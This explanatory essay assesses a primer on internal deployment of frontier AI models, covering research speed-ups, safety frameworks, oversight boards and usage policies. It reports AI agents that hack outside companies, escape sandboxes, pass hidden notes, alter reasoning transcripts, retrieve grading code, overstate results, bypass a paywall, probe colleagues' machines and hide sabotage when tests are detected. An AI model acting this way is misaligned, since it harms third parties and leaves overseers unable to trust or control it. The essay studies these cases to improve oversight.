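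In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that the gap will widen anyway. A fixed delay covers more progress when progress is faster. On Anthropic's figures, a two-month delay used to cover about 2.6 points of progress and now covers 4.8. Patel also expects the delay itself to grow, because releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't advance research. Companies have to build the filters and the interface, make arrangements with cloud partners, deal with lawyers, and train the model in things customers want, such as designing slides. He adds that releases may become unpopular once each one threatens another group of workers. He proposes requiring companies to release a model before using it to build the next one.

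These are better reasons to expect a gap than the primer's because they don't depend on anyone choosing secrecy, but they are still forecasts. No published evidence so far shows that a leading company has kept its best model internal for as long as the model was in use, though seven months of data from Anthropic can hardly rule that out.

### Does internal use speed up AI research?

Internal use at Anthropic probably bears out the argument. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This is a doubling in the sense used earlier, meaning about two ordinary years of progress in one.

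The estimate is uncertain. METR's main calculation gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when every developer's models were included. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for that drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

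The estimated speed-up also depends heavily on when the acceleration is assumed to have begun. In the spring figures, it is 1.86 if the acceleration began with the release of Opus 4.5, but 4.28 if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6, because the new trend then depends almost entirely on the jump to Mythos Preview. METR's autumn estimate is close to the lower number, which suggests that the jump was partly a one-off.

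METR guessed, with a good deal of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed, which would mean that AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.7. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought factors other than AI had played a part in late 2025.

That arithmetic helps reconcile Anthropic's statements with METR's. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. A true figure of 1.7 would fit both that statement and METR's. According to Brinsa's (2026) *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's public risk report in August had described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2", but the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but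 called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic uses a doubling as a yardstick in its safety assessments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

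Larger figures than these have been published, but they measure something narrower. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company also reported that using Mythos made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean AI help was worth as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour on the clock, including time spent in meetings and thinking. It considers this very unlikely. Engineers could merge eight times as much code while research moves twice as fast if the research is limited by something other than writing code, such as computing power or good judgment about what to try.

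Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed that to more computing power and organisational investment.

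Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both statements may be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a company needs more research effort every year to hold its pace. AI could be supplying that extra effort, and so be a major factor in the gains, without making the curve steeper. Kavukcuoglu may also have been speaking loosely. An index that the company tracked over time is better evidence than a remark in an interview, so Google DeepMind still counts as a case without a clear speed-up.

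The difference between the two companies is broadly consistent with one observer's earlier judgment. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* had put Anthropic's engineering speed-up ahead of OpenAI's, and Google DeepMind's well behind both. It attributed Anthropic's lead over OpenAI to having internal models that were more useful for engineering and to adapting better to using them.

Speeding up researchers is also different from replacing them. Epoch AI tested replacement directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already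 knew of the method, so their results are little evidence that models can invent one.

Both of the original models also overstated their results in their write-ups. This is a small example of the problem Pistillo and colleagues describe, in which people oversee AI research through reports whose content the AI systems select. A manager who read only the write-ups would have thought research automation was further along than it was.

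METR's findings at Anthropic agree with Epoch AI's on this point. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at the company saw "signs of life". So the primer was right that internal use would speed up research, at least at one leading company. The later stages it describes, in which AI systems run the research themselves and each generation accelerates the next, had not arrived by the end of 2026. They may not be far off, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

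### Has internally run AI caused harm?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

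The agents had also breached a second company. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In late September it disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on 16 November, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Inside OpenAI, five agents ran commands on the company's research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to the company's own account, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (November 2026).

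The public first heard about the attack from the victim, Hugging Face, which by 20 July had disclosed that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, without saying whose it was. On 21 July Fortune reported OpenAI's statement that the attack was the work of its models. News of the second company followed on 29 July. On 6 August it emerged that the agents had been passing notes to one another for months beforehand. By 26 August OpenAI had published a technical report showing that its monitoring had failed to flag what they were doing. This timeline comes from the coverage linked in the Fortune article *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026).

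Outsiders knew within weeks what had happened and who was responsible, which is quick for a corporate security breach. But the preceding months of unnoticed communication became public only because the attack did. If the agents had stayed on OpenAI's own computers, there would have been no victim to report anything, and it would have been up to OpenAI to find the problem and decide whether to disclose it. On this point, the incident supports the primer's concern about events that leave no trace outside the company.

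#### Internal deployment or testing?

The primer's definition of internal deployment, read literally, covers the incident, because only OpenAI had access to the agents and was using them. But the primer's proposed procedure puts testing before internal deployment, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so this was more accurately a testing failure. The incident fits METR's January 2025 warning that a model can do harm before its developer has finished evaluating it. It also shows a weakness in the primer's scheme, since an oversight board that meets after the tests can't prevent an accident during them.

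The same applies to most other known cases. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* lists Meta among the companies whose models reached real organisations in the same way.

A smaller incident at Anthropic is a truer example of internal deployment, because the model was doing ordinary work for its developer. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude was working on an internal statistics project when it got around a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia, without anyone asking it to. The harm was slight. Anthropic said that Claude had reached only aggregate counts, and no voter registration system or individual records.

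#### Were the safeguards weaker?

Stix and colleagues suspected that companies relax safeguards on internal models, but had no public evidence of it, and some has since emerged. OpenAI acknowledged that safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had been running without the monitoring and filters the company uses on public versions. Alan Chan, the lead author of the paper on intelligence explosions, told reporters in September that models inside the companies often haven't been through much safety testing. He thought running them with "cyber safeguards off" was potentially a factor in some of the incidents, but he didn't say which.

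Testers have a good reason to switch off safeguards when measuring hacking ability, because a model's refusals would hide how well it can hack. The admissions are therefore better evidence about tests than about everyday internal use. The best evidence about everyday use comes from a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research looked for holes in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the version that was running up to 21 July, so OpenAI was monitoring its agents, but not well enough. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected systems in actual use, though METR has not verified this, and it has since overhauled its safety controls more widely.

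#### Was it scheming?

Some of the agents' behaviour comes close to Apollo's definition. Sam Manning, one of Chan's co-authors, said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks and alter the transcripts of their own reasoning. They were doing something OpenAI had not intended, and at least some of them were hiding it. Until then, as Uuk and colleagues found, research on loss of control had offered no strong evidence that its results would hold outside the laboratory. Nobody had set up this incident to see whether the agents would deceive, so Summerfield and colleagues' objection to contrived experiments is weaker here.

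But the agents were only trying to find out how a test was scored, while the system in the primer gathers resources and sabotages safety research for its own long-term ends. The cases at Anthropic looked different again. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company judged that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and dismissed evidence that the systems they had entered were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. Chan also warned that the AI tools investigators used to review the OpenAI agents' records were "super, super unreliable", which is a reason for caution about any account of what the agents were doing.

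Under the categories in Apollo's *Playbook*, the known damage at Hugging Face looks more like a deviation than a bounded loss of control. The fit isn't perfect, because a deviation is supposed to be easy to contain, and OpenAI's monitors had missed the warning signs for months.

### What nobody outside can check

The prediction about concentrated power is the hardest to test, because it concerns a build-up that outsiders fail to notice. One condition for it, a speed-up that doesn't depend on unusual hardware purchases, does seem to hold at Anthropic, given METR's finding about training compute. Someone who watched only the company's chip purchases might have missed the speed-up.

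No company appears to have the enormous lead that the coup scenario requires. A company whose internal models are two months ahead of the ones it sells is in no position to dominate an economy, let alone overthrow a government, and in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still selling models of broadly similar strength. On the available evidence, the coup scenario looked no closer than in 2025. That evidence is thin, because companies with similar public models could have very different internal ones, and METR's study measured the gap between internal and public models only at Anthropic.

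The study also indicates how much an outsider can learn with a company's cooperation. Stix and colleagues thought it would be impossible to judge the risks of internal systems with confidence from outside. METR had inside access and published its main conclusions freely. But it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that the company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so the public has to take METR's word for the central finding. As Lorica notes, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

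Even so, outside reviews have found problems. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. Among other flaws, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based partly on its own tests. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read the models' written reasoning. The companies had to approve any non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the report.

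None of this work covers the facts that matter most for concentrated power, such as what a company's leaders use its best models for and how much computing power they devote to those uses. METR had planned to check a related figure, how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. Anthropic dropped that check midway through the study, before METR had reached a conclusion.

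## How would developers' safety frameworks be extended to internal models?

When the primer came out, safety frameworks mostly covered the checks a company should run before releasing a model. Stix and colleagues recommended running the same checks earlier, before staff start using the model for their work. If a result crossed a tripwire, the company would have to respond as it had promised, by limiting access, monitoring the system more closely, tightening security or, in the worst case, not using it at all.

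Companies' safety frameworks already contained most of what the recommendation requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists testing timetables and conditions for halting development among the features these frameworks share. The recommendation mainly changes when tests are due. If a company promises to test "before deployment" and means before release, it can test a model in May for a June launch even though its engineers have been using the model since February.

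### What happens when a model crosses a tripwire?

Many of the responses Stix and colleagues suggest come from ordinary computer security, such as expiring login credentials, separate networks and a log of every action. They also suggest requiring two people to approve sensitive steps, as with nuclear weapons. A response more specific to AI is to cap how much critical code a system may write by itself and strictly review whatever it writes.

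From the start, developers would need enough security to stop outsiders from stealing the weights, the system from copying itself out, and any employee from retraining it on a large scale unnoticed. By the time internal systems can replace a top AI researcher, Stix and colleagues want weight security of at least SL4, the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

That is the most specific tripwire in the primer. Stix and colleagues don't say how much deception in a test is too much, or how good at hacking a system must be before the company restricts it. They also leave it to future research to match security levels to tripwires. A company following the recommendation would have to write the hardest part itself, and one in a hurry could set its tripwires high.

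### Why scheming tests come first

Stix and colleagues ask for scheming tests, at a minimum, before anyone uses a new system internally, because a scheming model can deliberately do badly on tests for other dangers. They note that Google DeepMind's framework already had an initial approach to the related problem of deceptive alignment.

Apollo Research recommends that outside specialists help with the testing, because a company's own staff may not be neutral. The specialists would sign confidentiality agreements and might have to work on the company's premises, using machines they could not take data from. In return, they could read the model's written reasoning, train the model further, and connect it to the tools it would use in real work. They would also need enough time to do the testing.

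But a model that can fake its results in other tests can presumably fake a test of its honesty too, so testing for scheming first doesn't solve the problem. Stix and colleagues expect that companies will eventually have to assume that a scheming system has got through, and ask whether their safeguards would hold against it. Testers can study this by telling a model to attack the safeguards as hard as it can and seeing which attacks succeed, which doesn't require catching the model in a lie.

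Stix and colleagues also propose "coup evaluations", which would measure whether a system is able and willing to help a small group seize power. Nobody had yet built one, and they leave the idea to further research.

### One model, from training to daily use

Stix and colleagues set out six steps for the Internal Deployment Team, which runs tests, and the Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which makes decisions. As a hypothetical example, suppose again that a company finishes training a coding agent in January.

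The team first tests the agent with help from outside specialists. The agent is middling at hacking, but in 3 of 200 trial tasks it hides a failed test from the person who set the task. That crosses a tripwire in the company's safety framework, which already requires that, in such a case, a person approve every change the agent makes and monitoring software read all of its sessions. The team puts both safeguards in place.

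Next, the team's governance specialists write a system card and a report on the tests and safeguards. After reading them, the board asks for another round of tests to learn more about the three deceptive runs. It then approves the agent for 40 engineers working on customer products and writes a usage policy that keeps the agent away from the code that trains new models.

The team switches on access only now, in mid-February. The board gives the system card and the usage policy to the 40 engineers and, if the agent's abilities are relevant to national security, to a government agency.

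The sixth step lasts as long as the company uses the agent. The team keeps testing it and reports to the board. The board can review usage daily, audit permissions after a near miss, and call in more outside experts. Software flags unusual commands and can lock out a user who breaks the rules. In April an engineer discovers that the agent is good at running experiments overnight. This is a new use, so the team would test the agent for it and the board would decide whether to allow it.

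Separating the testers from the people who decide is sensible. By February the team has spent weeks on the agent and the team's colleagues are impatient to use it, so someone with less at stake should read the results. The board still depends heavily on what the team chooses to write down, so its power to ask for more tests matters.

### Anthropic: more coverage, looser promises

Anthropic revised its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, six times between May 2025 and July 2026. When the primer appeared, the policy still tied capability thresholds to safeguards that the company had to put in place. If it couldn't do so immediately, it promised to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. One threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks from misaligned goals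 and explain how it had reduced them.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its Opus 4.6 model had not crossed that threshold, but wrote that the judgment was becoming harder to make with confidence and was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, a complete rewrite of its safety framework.

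Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, explicitly covers internal models. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report, which must include any internal model that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than models in earlier reports. Any model it is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this threshold. If Anthropic makes such a judgment between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis of the model.

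The 30 days start when the company concludes that a model is significantly riskier, not when engineers first use it. If engineers got the coding agent in mid-February and the company reached that conclusion in mid-March, the analysis could appear in mid-April, two months after the engineers began using the agent. Stix and colleagues want the assessment finished before engineers start using the model, though they would not publish it.

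The promised responses have become weaker. Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has separated what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its recommendations to the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone, now include security at about SL4 and internal controls strong enough to bind its own chief executive. Anthropic does promise ambitious research on security and an "eyes on everything" system, which would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems.

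Anthropic still promises to delay a model in some circumstances, but these depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will hold back development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has better protections than its own. Neither condition seems likely to be met soon, because the leading companies are evenly matched and know little about one another's safeguards.

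Anthropic has also redefined its threshold for automated research. The threshold is crossed if models become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains a large part of the increase. Anthropic added in July that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI were only keeping progress from slowing down, however much slower it would otherwise have been.

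A threshold based on the pace of research makes sense if the worry is an intelligence explosion, which Anthropic says the threshold is meant to catch. It fits less well with loss of control, which Pistillo and colleagues argue can happen without any acceleration. A company could hand over much of its research to AI, see no change in its overall pace, and stay below the threshold. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned systems that could sabotage the training of their successors, and it names use inside AI companies as the most likely near-term case. But that threshold depends on whether sabotage is "plausible", which leaves a lot to judgment, and Anthropic's plan for it is to describe the risk in its reports.

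Anthropic's practice has come closer to the primer than its policy has. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, April 2026) highlights a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced as a gate before staff could use Mythos Preview widely as an agent. The review tests roughly what Stix and colleagues wanted tested first.

The testing period was also short, at 24 hours. According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, Anthropic acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use, and that long tasks on networked systems were hard to test properly in so little time. Testers can try more tasks in a day by running many copies of a model at once, but they can't watch all of a three-day task in 24 hours.

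### OpenAI: a gate at the edge of the sandbox

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to deploy it. This second rule can therefore require safeguards for internal models, and it had an effect in August 2026.

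On 7 August OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, not just training and tests. OpenAI also required its strictest isolation for work with the model, and a significant number of research jobs stayed on hold until they met the new standard. It acted before release, on only preliminary evidence. The Hugging Face break-in a month earlier had already pushed it to tighten its controls, so the Critical threshold wasn't the only reason for the restrictions. Still, this is the clearest case so far of a company restricting its own staff's work because a model had apparently reached a threshold the company had set in advance.

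In November OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it divides a model's path from training to release into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary. During research the model stays in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Internal deployment begins when staff use it outside the sandbox for real work, where it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk.

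Before that change, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. A model that writes its intention to cheat into its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting round security restrictions. Others replay records of employees' real work with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to see how the new model tends to behave in the same situations. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI also applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons to staff as to the public, and monitors everything its frontier models do internally.

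The monitoring is a large change since the primer, in which Stix and colleagues cited evidence that companies weren't monitoring internal use at all. But OpenAI's response to alerts has been uneven. Under its August rules, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 20 September an agent in training got out of its sandbox and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours. OpenAI has since arranged for such work to stop automatically, and says it can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

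OpenAI had learned earlier in the year that tests before internal use miss some problems. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model that could work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model got round restrictions in ways that the existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then let a limited group use it again. Stix and colleagues regard finding out when something goes wrong as the alternative to testing. OpenAI found these problems that way, but with few users and while monitoring the model.

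### What the companies have left out

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given an outside board the power to decide whether staff may use a new model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on the risk assessment and any deployment that follows. They inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that helps choose the directors. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only when the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals are creating similar risks anyway. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

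Outside experts on scheming are not a standard part of the gate either. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI uses third-party tests at the release stage, and only for its most capable models. Practice seems to have varied between companies when the primer was new. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 03* (July 2025), one company said that outside tests for scheming, situational awareness and hacking came before broad internal use, while another said that its outside tests came afterwards. The outside groups that began working inside OpenAI in November 2026 may change this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Transluce and Goodfire alongside Apollo, and describes a secure on-site environment of the kind Stix and colleagues had in mind. But the arrangement is a pilot, and the assessors have no veto.

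Neither company has announced tests for a model's willingness to help with a coup. Both have focused on misaligned models and misuse by outsiders, and have done less about the possible threat from their own leaders. In May 2025 Anthropic even narrowed its promises on insiders by excluding sophisticated ones from the people its security standard at the time had to stop. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger from automated research was sabotage by the AI system, not theft.

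### When does internal deployment begin?

A gate has to apply at a definite point. The primer's definition puts that point at the moment when a company makes a system available for its own use, but a model in development may never have such a moment. Researchers try out unfinished versions during training, and the people who run the tests are already using the model. Development also continues after training. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. If the coding agent got a little better every week, the board would either have to make about 50 decisions a year or approve the agent once and leave later versions unreviewed, even if they became very different.

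Stix and colleagues partly allow for this, since their team keeps testing and their board gets regular updates on systems that change. They don't say how large a change should require a new review. An older version of Anthropic's policy, in effect from October 2024, required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which combines growth in hardware with gains from better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. At the 9-fold annual growth used in an example in Anthropic's current policy, a fourfold increase in effective computing power would take about seven and a half months. If progress were twice as fast, it would take less than four. Under such a rule, a company tests more often when progress speeds up, without arguing over each small update. Version 3.4 of the policy relies instead on regular reports and on the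 company's judgment that a model is "significantly" riskier.

OpenAI's dividing line is easier to apply than the primer's because it depends on what a model can reach rather than who is using it. A company can usually tell whether it has let a model out of a sandbox, but models can also get out without permission, as they did before the Hugging Face attack. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

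OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues for a still earlier check. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and is still working on the rules. If OpenAI carries this out, the decision to let staff use a model will be one of several checks, which suits continuously changing models better than a single check.

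### Models that recognise a test

A tripwire works only if the model behaves in tests as it would in real use. Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. It did so most in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown or working with a lot of freedom. Suspecting a test won't necessarily change a model's behaviour, but the company can't tell how much of the good behaviour it saw would have happened without that suspicion.

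Results also depend on where a test begins. Mythos Preview did not sabotage the ordinary research tasks that the UK AI Security Institute gave it. But when the testers started it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued twice as often as earlier models and usually hid what it was doing. A deployment check that used only ordinary tasks would have passed the model.

A company learns much more when a model fails a scheming test than when it passes one. The primer's approach works well for a model that fails, because failure automatically triggers a response. If a model passes, the company should still start with a few users and narrow permissions, and expand both as evidence from real work comes in. OpenAI's replays of past coding work also help, since a test built from real tasks is harder for a model to recognise as a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines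 fixed tests with monitoring, simulated deployment and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

Tests of the safeguards deserve more emphasis than the primer gives them, because they don't depend on the new model cooperating. METR and Redwood Research did something similar when they looked for gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and found some.

### Does the plan really ask for nothing at first?

Stix and colleagues call their plan flexible and non-invasive because a company has to act only when a model crosses a tripwire. This is true of the restrictions, but the company would also have to test every highly advanced system, including the harmless ones, to learn whether it has crossed a tripwire. Under the primer, that means bringing in outside specialists, giving them time, writing a report and a system card, and waiting for a board to meet.

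Monitoring also costs money from the first day. OpenAI estimates that its expanded system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, though the figure varies a lot by type of work. A company might reasonably accept that expense. But an executive who agreed to the plan expecting it to cost nothing until something went wrong would be surprised, and the testing would be an obvious thing to cut.

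### Who can overrule the board?

Stix and colleagues prefer a board of outside experts because employees have more conflicts of interest. They suggest that a company could use part of an existing outside board or, at first, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Government officials might later take the seats for systems that affect national security. They concede in a footnote that an outside board can fail, since its strength depends on who can overrule or disband it. They cite OpenAI, whose directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

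Those directors had the legal power to dismiss him and still lost. The primer's board would have less power, because the company would appoint it and could presumably rewrite the document that gives it authority. Refusing approval would also be awkward once a model was finished and competitors might already be using theirs. Reviewing usage daily and deciding on every new system would be a heavy workload for outside experts with other jobs.

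A board like this could still be useful because it could force a company to write down its reasons, and a company that overruled it would at least know it was acting against advice. But overruling the board would have no serious consequences for the company unless someone outside found out. Under the primer's rules, the board could tell a government agency about a system it had approved, but Stix and colleagues don't say what it should do if the company ignores a refusal.

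## What would an internal usage policy contain, and who would read it?

When a board approves a new model, it must also decide which staff may use it and for what. Under the primer's proposal, the board records these decisions in an internal usage policy before anyone gets access. Stix and colleagues compare the policy to the terms of service that customers accept, because employees would also have to agree to limits on how they use the model.

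Stix and colleagues recommend at least two tiers of access, based on need. Selected staff, such as a security research team, would get full access, possibly after a security clearance. Others, such as product and sales staff, would get limited access or none, and someone who needed only one feature would get only that feature. Users might also have to take training first and practise responding to an incident.

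The policy would cover both people and AI systems that use the model. Stix and colleagues borrow Google DeepMind's idea of treating an AI system as a "principal" with its own identity and permissions. Otherwise, an agent may inherit the permissions of whoever started it. When OpenAI was testing new safeguards on its long-running model, the agent found a resource missing and went looking around. It logged into other machines assigned to the employee it was working for and tried unsuccessfully to get into colleagues' machines. With a separate login for the agent, OpenAI could have confined it to the one machine it needed.

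Stix and colleagues also want permissions to narrow as models become more capable. OpenAI did roughly this in August 2026, when it monitored Astra more widely than its weaker models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) adds tighter limits on the networks and tools that the company's more capable models can reach.

Anthropic, by contrast, has given Claude more access. According to quotations in Feedbagel's *How Anthropic contains Claude's expanding access across its products*, a year earlier the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine. Anthropic reasons that risk depends on both how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, and that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely even as the possible damage has grown.

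That is a fair objection to tying permissions to capability alone, because a more capable model may also behave better. But the company would need to know how well the model behaves, which is hard to establish if the model can recognise tests. A company that relaxes its limits should have evidence from monitored work as well as good test results.

### An example policy

Suppose the company with the coding agent trains a successor that can find unknown flaws in well-defended software. Its board might write something like this:

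| User | May | May not | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 security researchers | Use the full model, including a version without refusal filters, to attack copies of the company's systems | Attack outside systems or retrain the model | Clearance, training, and access that expires after 30 days |
| 300 product staff | Have the model write and fix code for customer products | Turn off filters or connect the model to training code | A person reviews every change |
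| One automated research agent | Send the model coding tasks for approved experiments | Start training runs, approve its own changes or give other agents access | Its own login, no internet access and a fixed computing budget |

If later tests showed the model had become better at hiding what it does, the board could end product staff's access to it and require a person to approve each experiment before the research agent runs it.

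The policy could also contain the cap on critical code that Stix and colleagues suggest. For example, it might limit the model's unreviewed changes to 20% of all changes to training code. The company would first have to decide which code is critical and track who wrote each change. A percentage cap also becomes more permissive as output grows. At 1,000 changes a month, it allows 200 unreviewed ones, but if AI raises the total to 10,000, it allows 2,000, and a saboteur might need only one. For the most sensitive files, such as those that control monitoring, a flat ban on unreviewed changes makes more sense.

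A cap on everything the model writes would be much harder to adopt than a cap on unreviewed code. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. A company in that position could still cap unreviewed code if it had enough people to review the rest.

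### What readers could learn

Under the primer's proposal, a company would disclose the policy only to selected readers. Staff with access to a model would get it because they may use the model for one task without knowing about its dangerous abilities or the company's other plans for it. A government agency might also get it once internal models matter to national security. The public would get at most an outline of the arrangements, such as whether an oversight board exists, who sits on it and how it exercises oversight.

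An agency reading the example would learn that 312 people and one AI agent can direct the company's strongest model, and that only 12 of those people can use it without filters. The agency could learn even more by comparing versions. If the next policy dropped the product staff and added a five-person group that reports to the chief executive and whose permitted use is "strategy", the agency would have good reason to ask questions. Stix and colleagues hope for this kind of early warning.

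Someone has to compare the policy with logs of actual use to find out whether people follow it. Anthropic, for example, introduced filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access through these platforms. Anyone relying on a written rule that the filters covered all users would have been wrong for those eleven months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists another lapse that the company disclosed, in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

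Companies can also miss their deadlines. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company published its analysis of the model's risks six weeks later, on 7 April. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this probably broke Anthropic's own rule, which allowed 30 days for some internal deployments. Outsiders could make that argument only because the rule was public.

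### Why it bears on concentrated power

Scheming tests check whether a model has aims of its own. In the primer's coup scenario, the model obeys an executive, so it could pass every scheming test and still be dangerous. Capability tests, such as those for persuasion or hacking, would show that someone could misuse the model, but not who was in a position to. A usage policy covers who can use the model, so it can deny any small group unrestricted access, and it gives readers a way to notice if a group with that access appears.

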